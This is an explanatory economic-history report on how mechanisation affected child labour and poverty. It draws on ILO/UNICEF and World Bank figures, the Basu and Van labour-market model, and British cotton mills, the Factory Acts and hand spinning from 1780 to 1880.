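# Automation, child labour and poverty: what past mechanisation did and what AI might do

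## What child labour and poverty mean, and how machines can change them

Child labour is work that a child is too young to do, or that harms the child's health or schooling. It was common almost everywhere for most of history, and it is now rare in rich countries but still widespread in poor ones. Some people expect automation, especially artificial intelligence, to make goods so cheap that no one is poor and no child has to work. Machines have been taking over human tasks for about 250 years, so there is a long record to test that expectation against.

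### Who counts as a working child, and who as poor

The current world figures on working children come from *Child Labour* (2025), a report by two United Nations agencies, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the children's agency UNICEF. The count starts with children's employment, which covers work by anyone aged 5 to 17 for pay or profit, inside or outside the family, and some unpaid production for the household's own use, such as growing food. It excludes chores at home, such as cooking or minding a sibling.

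Child labour is a narrower category than employment, and its definition depends on the child's age. For children under 12, any employment counts. From 12 to 14, employment counts if it takes up 14 hours a week or more, or if it is hazardous. From 15 to 17, only hazardous work counts, which statisticians define as work in mining, quarrying, construction or any of 41 listed occupations, or work of 43 hours or more a week. A 13-year-old who does ten hours of safe work a week on the family's plot is therefore in employment but not in child labour, while her 10-year-old brother, who weeds beside her, is in child labour.

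When chores are left out, the child labour rate among children aged 5 to 14 is about 8 per cent. Adding those who do 21 hours or more of housework a week raises it to about 11 per cent and makes it higher for girls than for boys. Historical sources seldom allow such fine distinctions. Most research on the past uses industrial surveys or censuses. Goulart, Sobreira and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Led to the Decline of Child Labour in the European Periphery?* that these give only a partial picture. Such sources usually record children's employment, whether or not it harmed the child.

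By the modern definition, 137.6 million children were in child labour in 2024, or 7.8 per cent of all children aged 5 to 17, and 54 million of them did hazardous work. The total fell from 245.5 million in 2000 to 151.6 million in 2016, rose to 160 million in 2020, and then fell again. The ILO was still using the 2024 figure in June 2026, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *World must accelerate efforts to end child labour* (2026). These estimates combine surveys from 107 countries, which have 60 per cent of the world's children, with a statistical model for the rest. Household surveys also tend to miss children who live outside ordinary households, including many victims of trafficking.

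The world total combines very different regional trends. In Asia and the Pacific, the number of children in child labour fell from about 114 million in 2008 to 28 million in 2024. In sub-Saharan Africa, the rate fell from 25 to 22 per cent over the same years, but the child population grew so fast that the number rose from 65 to 87 million, nearly two thirds of the world total. Asian incomes per head nearly tripled between 2000 and 2024, which is consistent with the idea that prosperity ends child labour. But birth rates there also fell sharply, more children finished primary school, and the share of children with some social protection roughly doubled, so it is impossible to tell from the regional trend how much of the decline was due to economic growth alone.

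What a machine can do for these children depends on where they work. Agriculture accounts for 61 per cent of child labour, services for 27 per cent and industry for 13 per cent. Most of the farm work takes place on smallholdings or as part of a family's subsistence. The latest world figures for work within families are for 2020 and come from the preceding edition of ILO and UNICEF's *Child Labour*. That year, 72 per cent of all child labour, and 83 per cent among children under 12, took place within families, mainly on family farms or in very small family businesses. In more recent surveys from 16 countries, half of the children in child labour were farming, fetching water or collecting firewood for their own household's use. The typical child labourer today is therefore a young child working on a family plot in Africa, rather than in a factory or for an employer who might buy a robot.

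Poverty is simpler to define. The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts their number at 811 million in 2026, about one person in ten. This figure is a projection from national accounts; the last year with enough survey data is 2024, when the number was 824 million. In 1990 it was around 2.3 billion, and the World Bank's *Poverty* overview attributes most of the fall since then to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. The fall has nearly stopped. The poverty rate in 2026 is the same as in 2019, and if economies grow as they did over the past decade, both the rate and the number will be higher in 2030 than now.

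The world economy can evidently grow for years while the poorest people gain little. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption per person rose by about 70 per cent between 1990 and 2026, from $13 to $22 a day, while the average among the extremely poor rose by about 10 per cent, from $1.80 to $1.95. Part of this difference comes from how extreme poverty is defined. Anyone who passes $3.00 a day leaves the group, so the average of those who remain can never pass $3.00, however many people escape. The Bank's regional figures don't have that flaw, and they show growth close to zero among the poorest in sub-Saharan Africa between 2019 and 2025.

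According to the Bank's analysis of work, nearly all poor households have one productive asset, their own capacity to work. The employment rate of adults in these households is only 6 percentage points below that of other adults, but they earn far less. Raising their earnings to the level of comparable workers who are not poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half, while closing the employment gap would cut it by a fifth. Most of the extreme poor, then, live in households where adults work for very little pay, so a machine that changes the value of an hour of their work will matter more to them than one that lowers the price of things they seldom buy.

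### Three channels

A machine can change the demand for the particular jobs that children do, an effect this report calls the task channel. It can reduce that demand by doing the child's job, or by being so heavy or complicated that only an adult can run it. It can also increase demand by breaking a craft into simple, light steps that a child can do as well as a man, for a fraction of the pay. Goulart and colleagues conclude from the historical literature that the effect depends on the type of technology, and that the early effect may differ from the later one. In *The Determinants of Child Labor*, Brown, Deardorff and Stern (2002) write that the central issue for employers is how far mothers, young women or machines can supply whatever is special about a child's labour.

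Through the income channel, machines affect child labour by changing what adults earn. If a machine makes an adult more productive and the employer raises their pay, the family can do without the child's wage. Goulart and colleagues cite studies from Vietnam, Brazil and Turkey in which child labour fell as families' incomes rose. If the machine replaces the adult instead, the family may need the child's wage more than before.

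Higher income can also increase child labour, however. Brown and colleagues consider a mother whose wage rises. The family has more money, which favours school, and each birth now costs more in lost earnings, which favours having fewer children and educating each one more. Yet if she goes out to work, someone else has to do the housework, and that may be her daughter. Researchers in some farming regions have found that children of better-off households work more, because their families have more land and nobody else available to work it. Economists call this the wealth paradox, since a family with more land is richer and in theory should educate its children for longer. In India, one study cited by Goulart and colleagues found that economic growth can raise child labour in the short run, because busy employers want more workers, including children.

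Machines also affect child labour by changing the return to schooling. Machines that need educated operators widen the gap between skilled and unskilled pay, which gives parents a reason to keep a child in class. Machines that make a skill worthless, or that raise what a child can earn this year, weaken that reason. Parents must also be able to afford school, which costs money now and raises earnings only years later. A family that could borrow against the child's future earnings would often choose school. A family without credit gives up some of those future earnings for income now by sending the child to work. Brown and colleagues report a study of 172 countries in which child labour was lower where banks lent more to private borrowers. A comparison across countries cannot rule out that rich countries simply have both more bank lending and fewer working children, but the mechanism is plausible,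 because a family that cannot pay for school cannot respond when an education becomes more valuable.

More schooling does not always mean less work. ILO and UNICEF report that over two thirds of children in child labour who are of compulsory school age attend school, although they are behind their classmates in reading and arithmetic. Work conflicts more with school as children get older. Nearly 60 per cent of those aged 15 to 17 in child labour are out of school, compared with 14 per cent of others their age. Several studies of school programmes have found that enrolment rose by more than children's work fell, because some of the extra hours in class replaced play and rest.

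Goulart and colleagues made a rare attempt to weigh these influences against each other over a long period. They compared yearly estimates of the share of Portuguese children at work during much of the twentieth century with data on laws, schooling, family size, income and technology. They used cointegration, a method for finding variables that keep a stable long-run relationship even though each one drifts. Rising enrolment, better schools and women's changing place in the labour market had the strongest and most robust links to the decline in child labour. Income and higher productivity in farming and industry also contributed, and minimum-age and compulsory schooling laws contributed less. This ranking is uncertain because it comes from a single country where many slow trends ran in the same direction, and because the researchers knew when parliament passed each law but had no measure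 of enforcement.

### The Basu and Van model

*The Economics of Child Labor* (Basu and Van, 1998) models children's work and adults' pay together, which explains why a small change can sometimes have a large effect while a large change has none. The model's first assumption, the luxury axiom, is that parents send a child to work only if adult earnings fall below some threshold. It gets its name from treating a child's free time as a luxury that the family buys as soon as it can. The second, the substitution axiom, is that employers can replace adults with children at a fixed rate. Together, these assumptions create a loop in which working children add to the supply of labour and push adult pay down, and low adult pay leads parents to send children to work.

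Suppose there are *N* families, each with one adult and one child, and a child does a fraction *g* of an adult's work. Let *w*(*L*) be the wage for one adult's worth of labour when families offer *L* units in total; it falls as *L* rises. Let *s* be the threshold. If no child works, *L* equals *N*. If every child works, *L* equals (1 + *g*)*N*. Both situations can last when

*w*(*N*) ≥ *s* > *w*((1 + *g*)*N*).

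Suppose there are 100 families, each with one adult and one child. A child does 0.4 times as much work as an adult, and the threshold wage is 10. If only the adults work, there are 100 units of labour and the wage is 12, which is above the threshold, so no parent sends a child to work. If all the children work too, there are 140 units and the wage is 8, so every parent sends a child to work. Both situations sustain themselves, even though the parents, children and technology are the same.

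Families are poorer in the second case. An adult and child together earn 11.2 (8 plus 3.2), although the adult alone could earn 12 in the first. But no family can reach the first case by itself. If one child stops working, the supply of labour barely changes, so the adult wage stays at about 8 and the family loses the child's 3.2.

If the wage falls in a straight line between the two points, the tipping point comes when half the children work. Labour is then 120 units and the wage is at the threshold of 10. If more than half work, adult pay is below the threshold and the remaining children start working too, while if fewer than half work, pay is above it and those children stop.

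A machine enters the example by changing the wage that employers will pay for a given amount of labour.

| Case | Adult wage if no child works (100 units) | Adult wage if every child works (140 units) | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 8 | Either outcome |
| Machine makes labour more valuable | at least 11 | 11 | No child labour |
| Machine makes labour slightly more valuable | at least 9.5, here 13 | 9.5 | Either outcome |
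| Machine replaces labour | 9 | at most 9 | Child labour only |

In the second row, adults earn 11 even when every child works, so parents withdraw their children. Labour becomes scarcer, the wage settles at 11 or higher, and child labour ends without any law. In the last row, adults earn only 9 even when no child works, so parents send their children to work. The extra labour can only lower the wage further, so child labour becomes unavoidable in an economy that might have been free of it.

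In the third row, the economy begins with its children at work. Adult pay rises from 8 to 9.5, a real gain of nearly a fifth, but every child stays at work. If a short boom had raised the wage to 11 instead, the children would have left work and stayed out after the boom ended, because with 100 units of labour the old wage is 12.

The task channel works by changing *g*, a child's worth to an employer as a fraction of an adult's. In the straight-line example, if a machine lowers *g* from 0.4 to 0.1, all the children together add only 10 units, the wage with everyone at work is 11, and the outcome with child labour disappears. If a machine instead raises *g* to 0.8, an economy without child labour can still last, but it takes only 25 working children, rather than 50, to move it to the outcome with child labour.

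Cheaper goods can also take children out of work, because what matters is the adult wage relative to prices. If machines cut the price of everything a family buys by a quarter, the threshold money wage falls from 10 to 7.5. An adult wage of 8 is then enough, and the children stop working. But if the same machines also cut the adult's money wage by a quarter, from 8 to 6, the family is no better off than before, and the children keep working.

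### When a ban works

Basu and Van concluded that where an economy has two possible outcomes, a ban on child labour may only need to move it from one to the other. Such a ban can therefore help families, although it looks cruel if parents send children to work to keep the household alive. In the starting example, a government that removes all 100 children from work reduces labour from 140 units to 100, and the wage rises from 8 to 12. Each family gains 0.8 even without the child's pay. No parent now wants to break the law, and no child would go back to work if the government repealed it the next year.

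A partly enforced ban does harm in the same economy, because it in effect transfers income from the families it reaches to the rest. Suppose inspectors reach only 30 of the 100 children. Labour falls to 128 units and the wage rises to 9.2, still under the threshold. The incomes of the 30 families that obey fall from 11.2 to 9.2, while those of the other 70 rise to about 12.9. To raise the wage past the threshold, the ban would have to remove more than half of the children from work and keep them out until the wage had adjusted.

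If the better outcome does not exist, even a perfectly enforced ban cannot create it. In the earlier example, the machine cuts the wage at 100 units to 9. If the wage with every child at work is 7, a family has 9.8 with the child's help and 9 under the ban. The ban makes the family poorer and leaves it below the threshold, so it has a strong reason to hide the child from the inspector. If the wage with every child at work were 6 instead, the ban would raise family income from 8.4 to 9, but parents would still want to evade it, and the government could never stop enforcing it. Which case applies to a given country is an empirical question, and economists have since studied real bans with that in mind.

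### What the result needs

The two axioms are not quite enough, because adult pay must also rise when children leave work. It will rise only a little if adults from elsewhere can take the vacant jobs, or if the industry sells at a world price and closes when labour costs go up.

Ownership also matters. On the straight line, when only adults work, total output is 1,700, of which 1,200 goes to wages and 500 to the owners of firms. When children work too, output is 2,100, of which 1,120 goes to wages and 980 to the owners. Employers therefore lose when child labour ends, even though every working family gains. If the working families owned the firms in equal shares, each would receive 9.8 in profit on top of an adult wage of 8, so no parent would need a child's earnings and the bad outcome could not arise. About a fifth of the profits, 2 per family, would be enough to bring each household up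 to the threshold. A cash payment of the same size would also work, and it could stop once the children had left work and the wage had risen to 12. The model implicitly assumes that workers and owners are different people.

A fair amount of evidence supports the luxury axiom, but the wealth paradox is an exception, in which parents put their children to work because they have land. The substitution axiom is doubtful where children do something that adults cannot do as well, or where adults use machines that a child cannot handle. The model also omits the schooling channel, because its parents consider this year's adult pay and ignore what an education would be worth.

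The model's assumption of a labour market fits the present least well. In the model, one family's decision affects others through wages, which suits a mill town where parents and children work for the same employers. But a child who weeds her parents' maize has no employer, and when she stops, the neighbours' pay hardly changes. A machine affects her mainly by changing the work on that plot and the income from the harvest.

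## Cotton mills in Britain, 1780–1880

The labour market in Britain's cotton towns closely resembled the one in the Basu and Van model. The mills employed many children from the 1780s, but by the early twentieth century children made up only a few per cent of the workforce. Historians disagree about when the decline began and whether better machines, higher family incomes or laws passed by Parliament caused it.

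Most children with jobs never worked in a cotton mill. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) estimates that in 1851 cotton employed about a tenth of the working children aged 8 to 12 in England and Wales, while farming and other primary trades employed more than a quarter. But the mills put children beside powered machinery earlier than other industries did and left better records.

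### The jobs that the machines created

Mills made yarn in stages, and every stage depended on small jobs done by hand. The carding engine, which changed little between the 1770s and 1850, combed raw cotton into a loose rope of fibres. It needed constant tending, much of it by children. The water frame, which Richard Arkwright and his partners set to work at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, drew out the cotton with rollers and twisted it. The threads often broke, and a piecer, usually a child, joined the ends. Other children, called doffers, replaced full bobbins with empty ones. Neither job needed much strength or training.

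The spinning mule made finer yarn by stretching it from a moving carriage. A skilled spinner, usually a man, ran the early mules with a small team of piecers. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, reports that about half of the mill workers under 18 were employed by another worker rather than by the mill-owner. Few of the piecers were the spinners' own children. Galbi (1997), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, studied mill rosters from 1818 and 1819 and found that only about one piecer in eight shared a surname with the spinner they worked for.

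Power looms, which wove yarn into cloth, created little direct work for young children. At Quarry Bank, a large mill in Cheshire, none of the 140 people in the weaving rooms in 1851 was under 13. But children did much of the winding of yarn onto fresh bobbins before weaving. Children in industrial districts started work at eight and a half on average, compared with ten nationally, according to Brewminate's *Child Labor and the Industrial Revolution*.

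### Parish apprentices

The first mills ran on water power, so their owners built them beside fast rivers, often far from any town. When Samuel Greg opened Quarry Bank in 1784, the nearby village of Styal had only about 420 inhabitants. Greg brought in children from workhouses around the country as parish apprentices. He gave them food, clothes and lodging but no wages, and the parishes that sent them no longer had to pay for their keep. Tuttle, an economic historian, cites an estimate that around 1784 apprentices made up a third of the workers in country mills, and 80 to 90 per cent in some of them.

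Jedediah Strutt's mills at Belper in Derbyshire also stood on an isolated river site and employed children from the start, but the Strutts never took parish apprentices. Greg relied on them until about 1815 and used a few until 1847. By then, steam engines had allowed other owners to build in towns, where they could hire the children of local families, and Greg's firm was hiring former apprentices and their children.

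The income channel could not help apprentices, because higher adult pay can take a child out of work only if the child has parents who receive it. Apprentices were also among the worst treated children. In the 617 memoirs of working-class men that the historian Jane Humphries describes for VoxEU, unpaid orphans were more likely to suffer violence than children who worked for wages, because an overseer could not motivate an apprentice with piece rates or threaten to sack him.

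### The dispute about the years before 1835

In a survey of 143 water mills in 1788, children made up two thirds of the workers on powered machinery. In a survey of 982 mills in 1835, people under 18 made up 43 per cent. The earlier survey did not define a child, so the size of that fall is uncertain, but local figures with a fixed age limit also show a fall. Between 1816–19 and 1835, the share of cotton workers under 18 fell from 47 to 39 per cent in Manchester, from 58 to 36 in Stockport and from 65 to 47 in Preston. These falls came before inspectors began to enforce the Factory Act of 1833, the first with real enforcement powers.

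In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, the economic historian Clark Nardinelli (1980) concluded that new technology reduced the demand for child workers, rising incomes reduced the supply, and the Factory Acts did not cause the long-term decline (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). He argued that the spread of steam power should have lowered the average proportion of children in the mills. In the districts and factories with figures for 1835, that proportion was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. He also pointed to the self-acting mule, whose carriage moved without the spinner's effort.

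Galbi tested the steam argument using 1838 data on 63 English towns whose mills employed about 187,000 people. Larger cotton towns tended to have more steam power and fewer children per man. When he allowed for the size of the local industry, steam power was no longer associated with fewer children per man, and towns with only water power employed fewer children relative to men. Self-acting mules became important only in the late 1830s, too late to explain an earlier fall in child labour. Economic historians also dispute whether working families' incomes rose much before then.

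His own explanation begins with the habits that mill work required, such as arriving on time every day, working steadily under supervision and keeping pace with a machine. Few adults had these habits in 1780. Men from farms made poor mill hands, and managers found it easier to train children. By the 1810s the first child workers had grown up, and a manager who needed an experienced adult could hire one.

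Several kinds of evidence support this. In 1833 a government inquiry asked mill managers to compare workers who had started in infancy with those who had started later. Of the 194 cotton managers in Cheshire, Derbyshire and Lancashire who replied, most had a view, and 84 per cent of those preferred the early starters. Managers had an interest in defending child labour, but they hired as if they believed what they said. When families from the south of England moved north under a government scheme in the 1830s, few of the adults got factory jobs, while their children did. In the contracts of boys aged 11 to 15, two years' experience raised pay by 18 per cent beyond the effect of age, and for girls it raised pay by 26 per cent. Half of the workers in a sample of mills in Manchester and Stockport had started before they were 10, and fewer than 8 per cent had started at 21 or later.

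These trained adults had a sizeable effect. According to Galbi's estimates, a town with twice the horsepower of another employed about 90 per cent more children but 120 per cent more men, other things being equal, so it had about 14 per cent fewer children for each man. Through this effect, the growth of the industry in Manchester and Stockport between 1818–19 and 1838 accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the fall in the ratio of children to men, leaving the rest unexplained. The adults who took over were available only because they had worked in the mills as children, so the result offers little support for the hope that machines will simply relieve children of work.

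Humphries, in *Child Labour and the British Industrial Revolution*, sees an upsurge in child labour in the same decades. Working men's autobiographies show more children working, and starting younger, in both new mills and old trades. Mechanisation had raised children's productivity relative to adults', men's wages faltered, families were large, and many fathers died, left or could not earn enough. She describes the result as a new equilibrium with more child labour, which resembles the worse of the two outcomes in Basu and Van's model. Memoirs have their own bias, since most poor men never wrote one and Humphries uses only men's, but they cover children whom no factory survey counted.

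The share of Manchester cotton workers who were under 18 fell by eight points between the surveys of the late 1810s and 1835, but their number roughly doubled if cotton employment in the town grew at its average rate for 1815–1841, about 4.9 per cent a year. The number of children living in the town grew by only about 70 per cent between 1818 and 1838, so the chance that a Manchester child worked in a mill probably did not fall. Nardinelli and Galbi explain why a mill of a given size needed fewer children, but the growth in the number of mills mattered just as much for the town's children.

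In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (2000), Humphries also questions whether Nardinelli's model of individual choice suits the decisions that put young children into such workplaces. Parish apprentices are the clearest example, since neither they nor their parents had much choice. Evidence on pay also casts doubt on the idea that industry made children's labour more valuable. *Children's work and wages in Britain, 1280-1860* traces a decline in children's pay relative to that of unskilled men, which began in the sixteenth century and did not reverse with industrialisation. If mills wanted more children, poor families could evidently supply them without a large rise in pay.

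### The children the census missed

You and Tertzakian studied the dispute using the mills' own records. They found only two firms with systematic records of child workers, Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills. An Act of 1844 required every mill to keep proof that its youngest workers were old enough and went to school, but mills had to keep the school registers for only six months. These two firms' records survive mostly because the firms were large and centralised. The children recorded were half-timers, aged 8 to 12, who worked for part of the day and attended lessons for another part.

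The researchers took the names of all half-timers in the school registers for the week of the census of 30 March 1851. They got the parents' names and home address from each child's age certificate, then searched for the family in the census within five miles of the mill. They found 153 of the 174 half-timers at the Strutt mills. The census gave 96 of them a job in cotton and listed the other 57 as scholars or, in four cases, with no occupation. At Quarry Bank they found 31 of 34 half-timers, 20 with a cotton job and 11 listed as scholars. Across both, 68 of the 184 children they found, or 37 per cent, worked in a mill but were not recorded as workers in the census. You and Tertzakian round this to a third.

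Calling a half-timer a "scholar" was partly accurate, but she spent about six and a half hours a day at work and three in class, and she attended school because the law made it a condition of the job. The mistakes came mainly from parents rather than census officials, because parents tended to report an older child's job and leave out a younger one's. In the Booth family at Belper, Lydia, 15, and Charles, 14, appear as cotton factory workers, while their sisters Eliza, 12, and Mary, 9, who worked in the same mills, appear as scholars. The younger children earned little and had usually started recently, which may be why their parents did not think of them as workers.

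If the census missed a third of child workers throughout the cotton industry, about 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in 1851. If it also missed a third in wool, silk and linen, the number was 72,000. Factory inspectors counted 56,000 in textile mills in 1835 and only 33,000 in 1838. Nardinelli used this fall in his account of the decline of child labour, but You and Tertzakian conclude that such a steep fall did not happen.

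Their figures do not quite prove that. Even without correction, the census shows about 48,000 children aged 8 to 12 in textiles, so most of the gap between 33,000 and 58,000 comes from the change of source. Inspectors counted workers in factories, while the census counted anyone with a textile occupation, including people who worked at home. The industry also grew in the 13 years between the two figures.

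Cotton alone gives a closer comparison. Inspectors counted about 17,500 children under 13 in English cotton mills in 1847, and the uncorrected 1851 census counted about 20,000 in England and Wales. The correction raises the census figure to nearly 30,000. If that is right, the inspectors must have missed many children too, because their returns show no rise in the children's share between 1847 and 1850. You and Tertzakian checked their estimate against Quarry Bank, which had one half-timer for every 4.5 men. The same ratio across the industry would give 34,000 children. They treat this as an upper limit, since large mills could employ children more easily than small ones.

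These numbers would also fit a sharp fall after 1835 and a recovery in the 1840s. The Strutt records cannot show whether this happened, because their counts begin in 1838, after the fall that the inspectors reported. In March 1838 children under 13 made up 17.9 per cent of the workforce. Their share rose to 22.0 per cent (about 258 children) in 1841 and fell to 11.5 per cent (122 children) in 1844. In the census week of 1851 the mills had 174. The number held steady between 1845 and 1860 and then fell.

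### From the spinning rooms to the winding room

In the spring of 1851, the wage books of Quarry Bank listed 406 people, including 36 children who worked as half-timers. Sixteen of the half-timers worked in winding, eleven in mule spinning and nine in carding. The three rooms with throstles, a faster successor to the water frame, had 46 workers and no half-timers.

Fifty years earlier, children had pieced and doffed at the water frames. Improvements to the frames meant that fewer threads broke, and the mill by then had experienced older workers, so young children no longer worked there. But the mill had also added mules and power looms and was making much more yarn. Mules still needed piecers, carding had hardly changed, and more yarn meant more winding. Children could therefore lose their work in one room to a machine and still be employed elsewhere in the mill, as long as output was growing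 and the next process still needed hand labour. The wage books do not give ages, and You and Tertzakian count anyone on full-time pay as an adult, so some of the people in the throstle rooms may have been 13 or 14.

Both firms used some of the best equipment in the country. Yet in the early 1840s the Strutt mills still employed about twice the proportion of children that inspectors reported nationally, which is evidence against the idea that advanced technology by itself drove children out. One reason to keep children was their low wages. A half-timer at Quarry Bank earned 1s 3d a week, half the starting wage for full-time work, for roughly two thirds of the hours. Another reason was to train future adult workers, a point on which You and Tertzakian agree with Galbi.

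Two large mills are a narrow base for conclusions about an industry with more than a thousand. Both were in company villages where the owners wanted whole families to settle. Both could pay for schooling and organise children's shifts, while many smaller firms stopped employing children when the law made it troublesome. The share of children in these mills may therefore be more representative of big employers than of the cotton industry as a whole. The census error is probably easier to generalise, because it came from parents' habits in filling in the form, although these may have differed between Manchester and Belper. You and Tertzakian, in *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (2026), describe work in progress on the wage books, which should show how far children's productivity changed as the machines did.

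### The Factory Acts and the half-time system

Parliament first limited children's work in cotton mills in 1802, but only for apprentices. In 1819 it banned cotton mills from employing anyone under 9 and limited those under 16 to 12 hours a day. There were no inspectors, so most offences went unpunished, and a worker who reported one risked never working in cotton again.

The Act of 1833 created four inspectors. It banned children under 9 from most textile mills, limited those aged 9 to 12 to nine hours a day and 48 a week, and required them to have two hours of school a day. People aged 13 to 17 could work 12 hours a day. The limits for children came into force in stages over 30 months. A surgeon had to certify that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old, but parents did not have to produce a record of baptism. The schooling was often worthless. The inspector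 Leonard Horner reported that one class met in a coal-hole and was taught by the man who stoked the boiler, and that a schoolmaster elsewhere could neither read nor write.

Children's hours no longer matched the adults' working day. Some owners set up complicated relays of children, others ran their mills without children for part of the day, and many stopped employing them. Parliament simplified the arrangement in 1844. It lowered the minimum age from 9 to 8, but cut children's working day to six and a half hours and raised their schooling to three hours. A mill could now use one set of children in the morning and another in the afternoon. According to Chapman, demand for children soon rose again, and employers had begun to see that without workers under 13 they would run short of skilled workers over 13.

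The official returns follow these changes closely. The shares up to 1870 are Chapman's, as Tuttle reports them, and cover children under 13. Those for 1878 and 1904 come from the numbers of half-timers in Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates.

| Year | Children as a share of cotton factory workers | Main rule at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 13.4% | Act of 1833 in law, but not yet enforced |
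| 1838 | 4.7% | Ages 9 to 12 limited to 48 hours a week, with school |
| 1847 | 5.8% | Half-time from age 8 |
| 1850 | 4.6% | Half-time from age 8 |
| 1856 | 6.5% | Half-time from age 8 |
| 1867 | 8.8% | Half-time from age 8 |
| 1870 | 9.6% | Half-time from age 8 |
| 1878 | 12.8% | Half-time from age 10, for most up to 14 |
| 1904 | 3.4% | Higher minimum age, compulsory schooling |

The best evidence that the 1833 Act worked is that the number of children in cotton factories fell from 28,700 to 12,300 between 1835 and 1838, just as inspectors began to enforce the limits. Steam power and family incomes do not change fast enough to explain that drop. Some of it may reflect false ages, though. Inspectors knew that parents overstated children's ages, and a 12-year-old tall enough to pass as 13 could work full time and would not be counted as a child. Tuttle also finds it fairly convincing that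 the laws did little to deter employers or parents, since fines were small and enforcement was weak. But in the memoirs Humphries studied, children lost their jobs for being under age often enough that she doubts the rules were ineffective.

The dispute over whether child labour declined before the law restricted it depends partly on which law is counted. Tuttle and Wegge, quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2024), treat an Act of 1847 as the first enforceable one and conclude that child labour had already peaked in the 1830s. If the law of 1833 is counted instead, the steepest fall in child labour recorded in the returns came after the law.

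The share of children among cotton workers doubled between 1850 and 1870, even though mills had better machines than before and by most accounts men's wages were rising. No simple account fits this rise well. The half-time system probably contributed, because it gave owners a lawful and convenient way to employ children. The Strutt mills again differed from the industry, since the number of children they employed fell after 1860 while the national share rose. Across the industry, neither the Act of 1844 nor twenty years of technical progress was ending child labour.

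### Compulsory schooling and the later decline

The Factory Act of 1874 raised the minimum working age to 9, and to 10 a year later. From 1875, most 13-year-olds also counted as children. Some families sent children to work early because the new minimum did not apply to those who had already started. Nardinelli attributes the large rise in child employment in 1874 to this. The wider definition of a child also explains part of the high figure for 1878.

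The Education Act of 1870 set up a public school system in England and Wales. Milner (2025), in *The Impact of State-Provided Education*, finds that the Act significantly improved the supply of schools and attendance, which in turn improved children's prospects as adults. An Act of 1876 further restricted child employment and created committees to pursue absent pupils. According to Norfolk Record Office's *Education in Norfolk*, attendance became compulsory for children aged 5 to 10 in 1880, and elementary schooling became free in 1891. Also from 1891, factories could not employ children under 11. These measures lowered the cost of school for poor families and made it harder for their children to find work.

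The census is a better guide to the 1870s than the factory returns because its age groups stayed the same. These figures come from Charles Booth's tables of occupations, which Tuttle reproduces. The number of workers under 15 in textiles and dyeing fell from 241,500 in 1851 to 196,400 in 1861, then stayed roughly level for a decade. Between 1871 and 1881 it fell from 198,300 to 141,500, a drop of 29 per cent. Over the same decade, the number of women and girls over 15 in these trades fell by only 4 per cent and the number of youths aged 15 to 20 rose slightly, so the industry had not simply shrunk.

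Mining used very different tools, but the number of boys under 15 in mines also fell by 29 per cent in the 1870s, while the number aged 15 to 20 rose by 17 per cent. A new spinning machine cannot explain why coal and metal mines lost the same proportion of their boys. The cause must have been something the two industries shared, such as schooling, age limits or better family incomes. Schooling and age limits fit the timing better, because the number of under-15s in both industries had barely changed in the 1860s. However, the drop may have been smaller than the census shows. If parents in 1851 already described young mill workers as scholars, they had a stronger reason to do so once school was compulsory.

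According to the factory returns, the number of half-timers in cotton kept falling after 1878, from 61,923 to 17,651 by 1904, although total employment in the mills grew by 8 per cent. Higher incomes probably made this easier, since parents who can manage without a child's wage are less likely to evade the law. Better machines may have reduced the cost to owners. But there is no evidence in the earlier record that either change would have brought the number down so far while mills could still legally hire eight-year-olds.

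Technology may also have influenced child labour laws. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Zilibotti and Doepke, 2005) models workers who favour a ban because children compete with them for jobs, unless their own children earn a large part of the family's income. In the model, technical change that raises the value of skill can lead enough workers to support a ban. Cotton workers were similarly divided. Some opposed the early Acts because they feared losing their children's earnings, while others hoped that limits on children's hours would shorten their own, since the mills could hardly run without children.

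The half-time system outlasted most of the conditions that produced it. In 1904, British factories, workshops and laundries still employed 37,265 half-timers, about two thirds of them in the textile mills of Lancashire and Yorkshire, according to Hansard's *Children as half timers in factories*. Bradford alone had 4,210.

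## British hand workers who lost their trades to machines

The cheap yarn and cloth that came out of the mills ended work that families had done at home for generations. On farms, a machine for threshing grain took away much of the labourer's winter employment. These changes cost more people their living than the cotton mills employed at any time before the 1860s. They also show the income channel working in reverse, as machines cut what adults earned. (Wages at the time were in shillings and pence, with 12 pence, or 12d, to the shilling.)

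### Hand spinning

Before the machines, women and children spun wool, flax and cotton on wheels at home, and merchants paid them by the pound of yarn. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people did this work in 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. According to *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), spinning employed up to a fifth of all women and children. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, and factories took over the trade.

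Nobody counted the unemployed, so Schneider relied on written descriptions. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and noted what work women could get. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published replies from 1,563 parishes to a similar question. Little or irregular work for women was reported by 34 per cent of the parishes, seasonal work by 19 per cent (some gave both answers) and no work at all by 14 per cent. Parishes with many people out of work had more reason to reply, so these shares may be too high. But Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources, and found that only one was short of women's work in Young's time, while half were by the 1830s.

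Economic historians dispute how much spinners earned, and therefore how much income their families lost. Robert Allen estimated 8d a day in 1750 and 12d in the early 1770s, and argued that such expensive labour gave inventors a reason to build spinning machines. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, checked these estimates against the account books of merchants, workhouses and spinning schools. One Essex merchant's cashbook records a Widow Watson bringing in 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks, about two pounds a week, whereas earlier historians had assumed that a spinner produced nearly a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider found average earnings of 3.7d a day for the 1750s and 4.5d for the 1770s.

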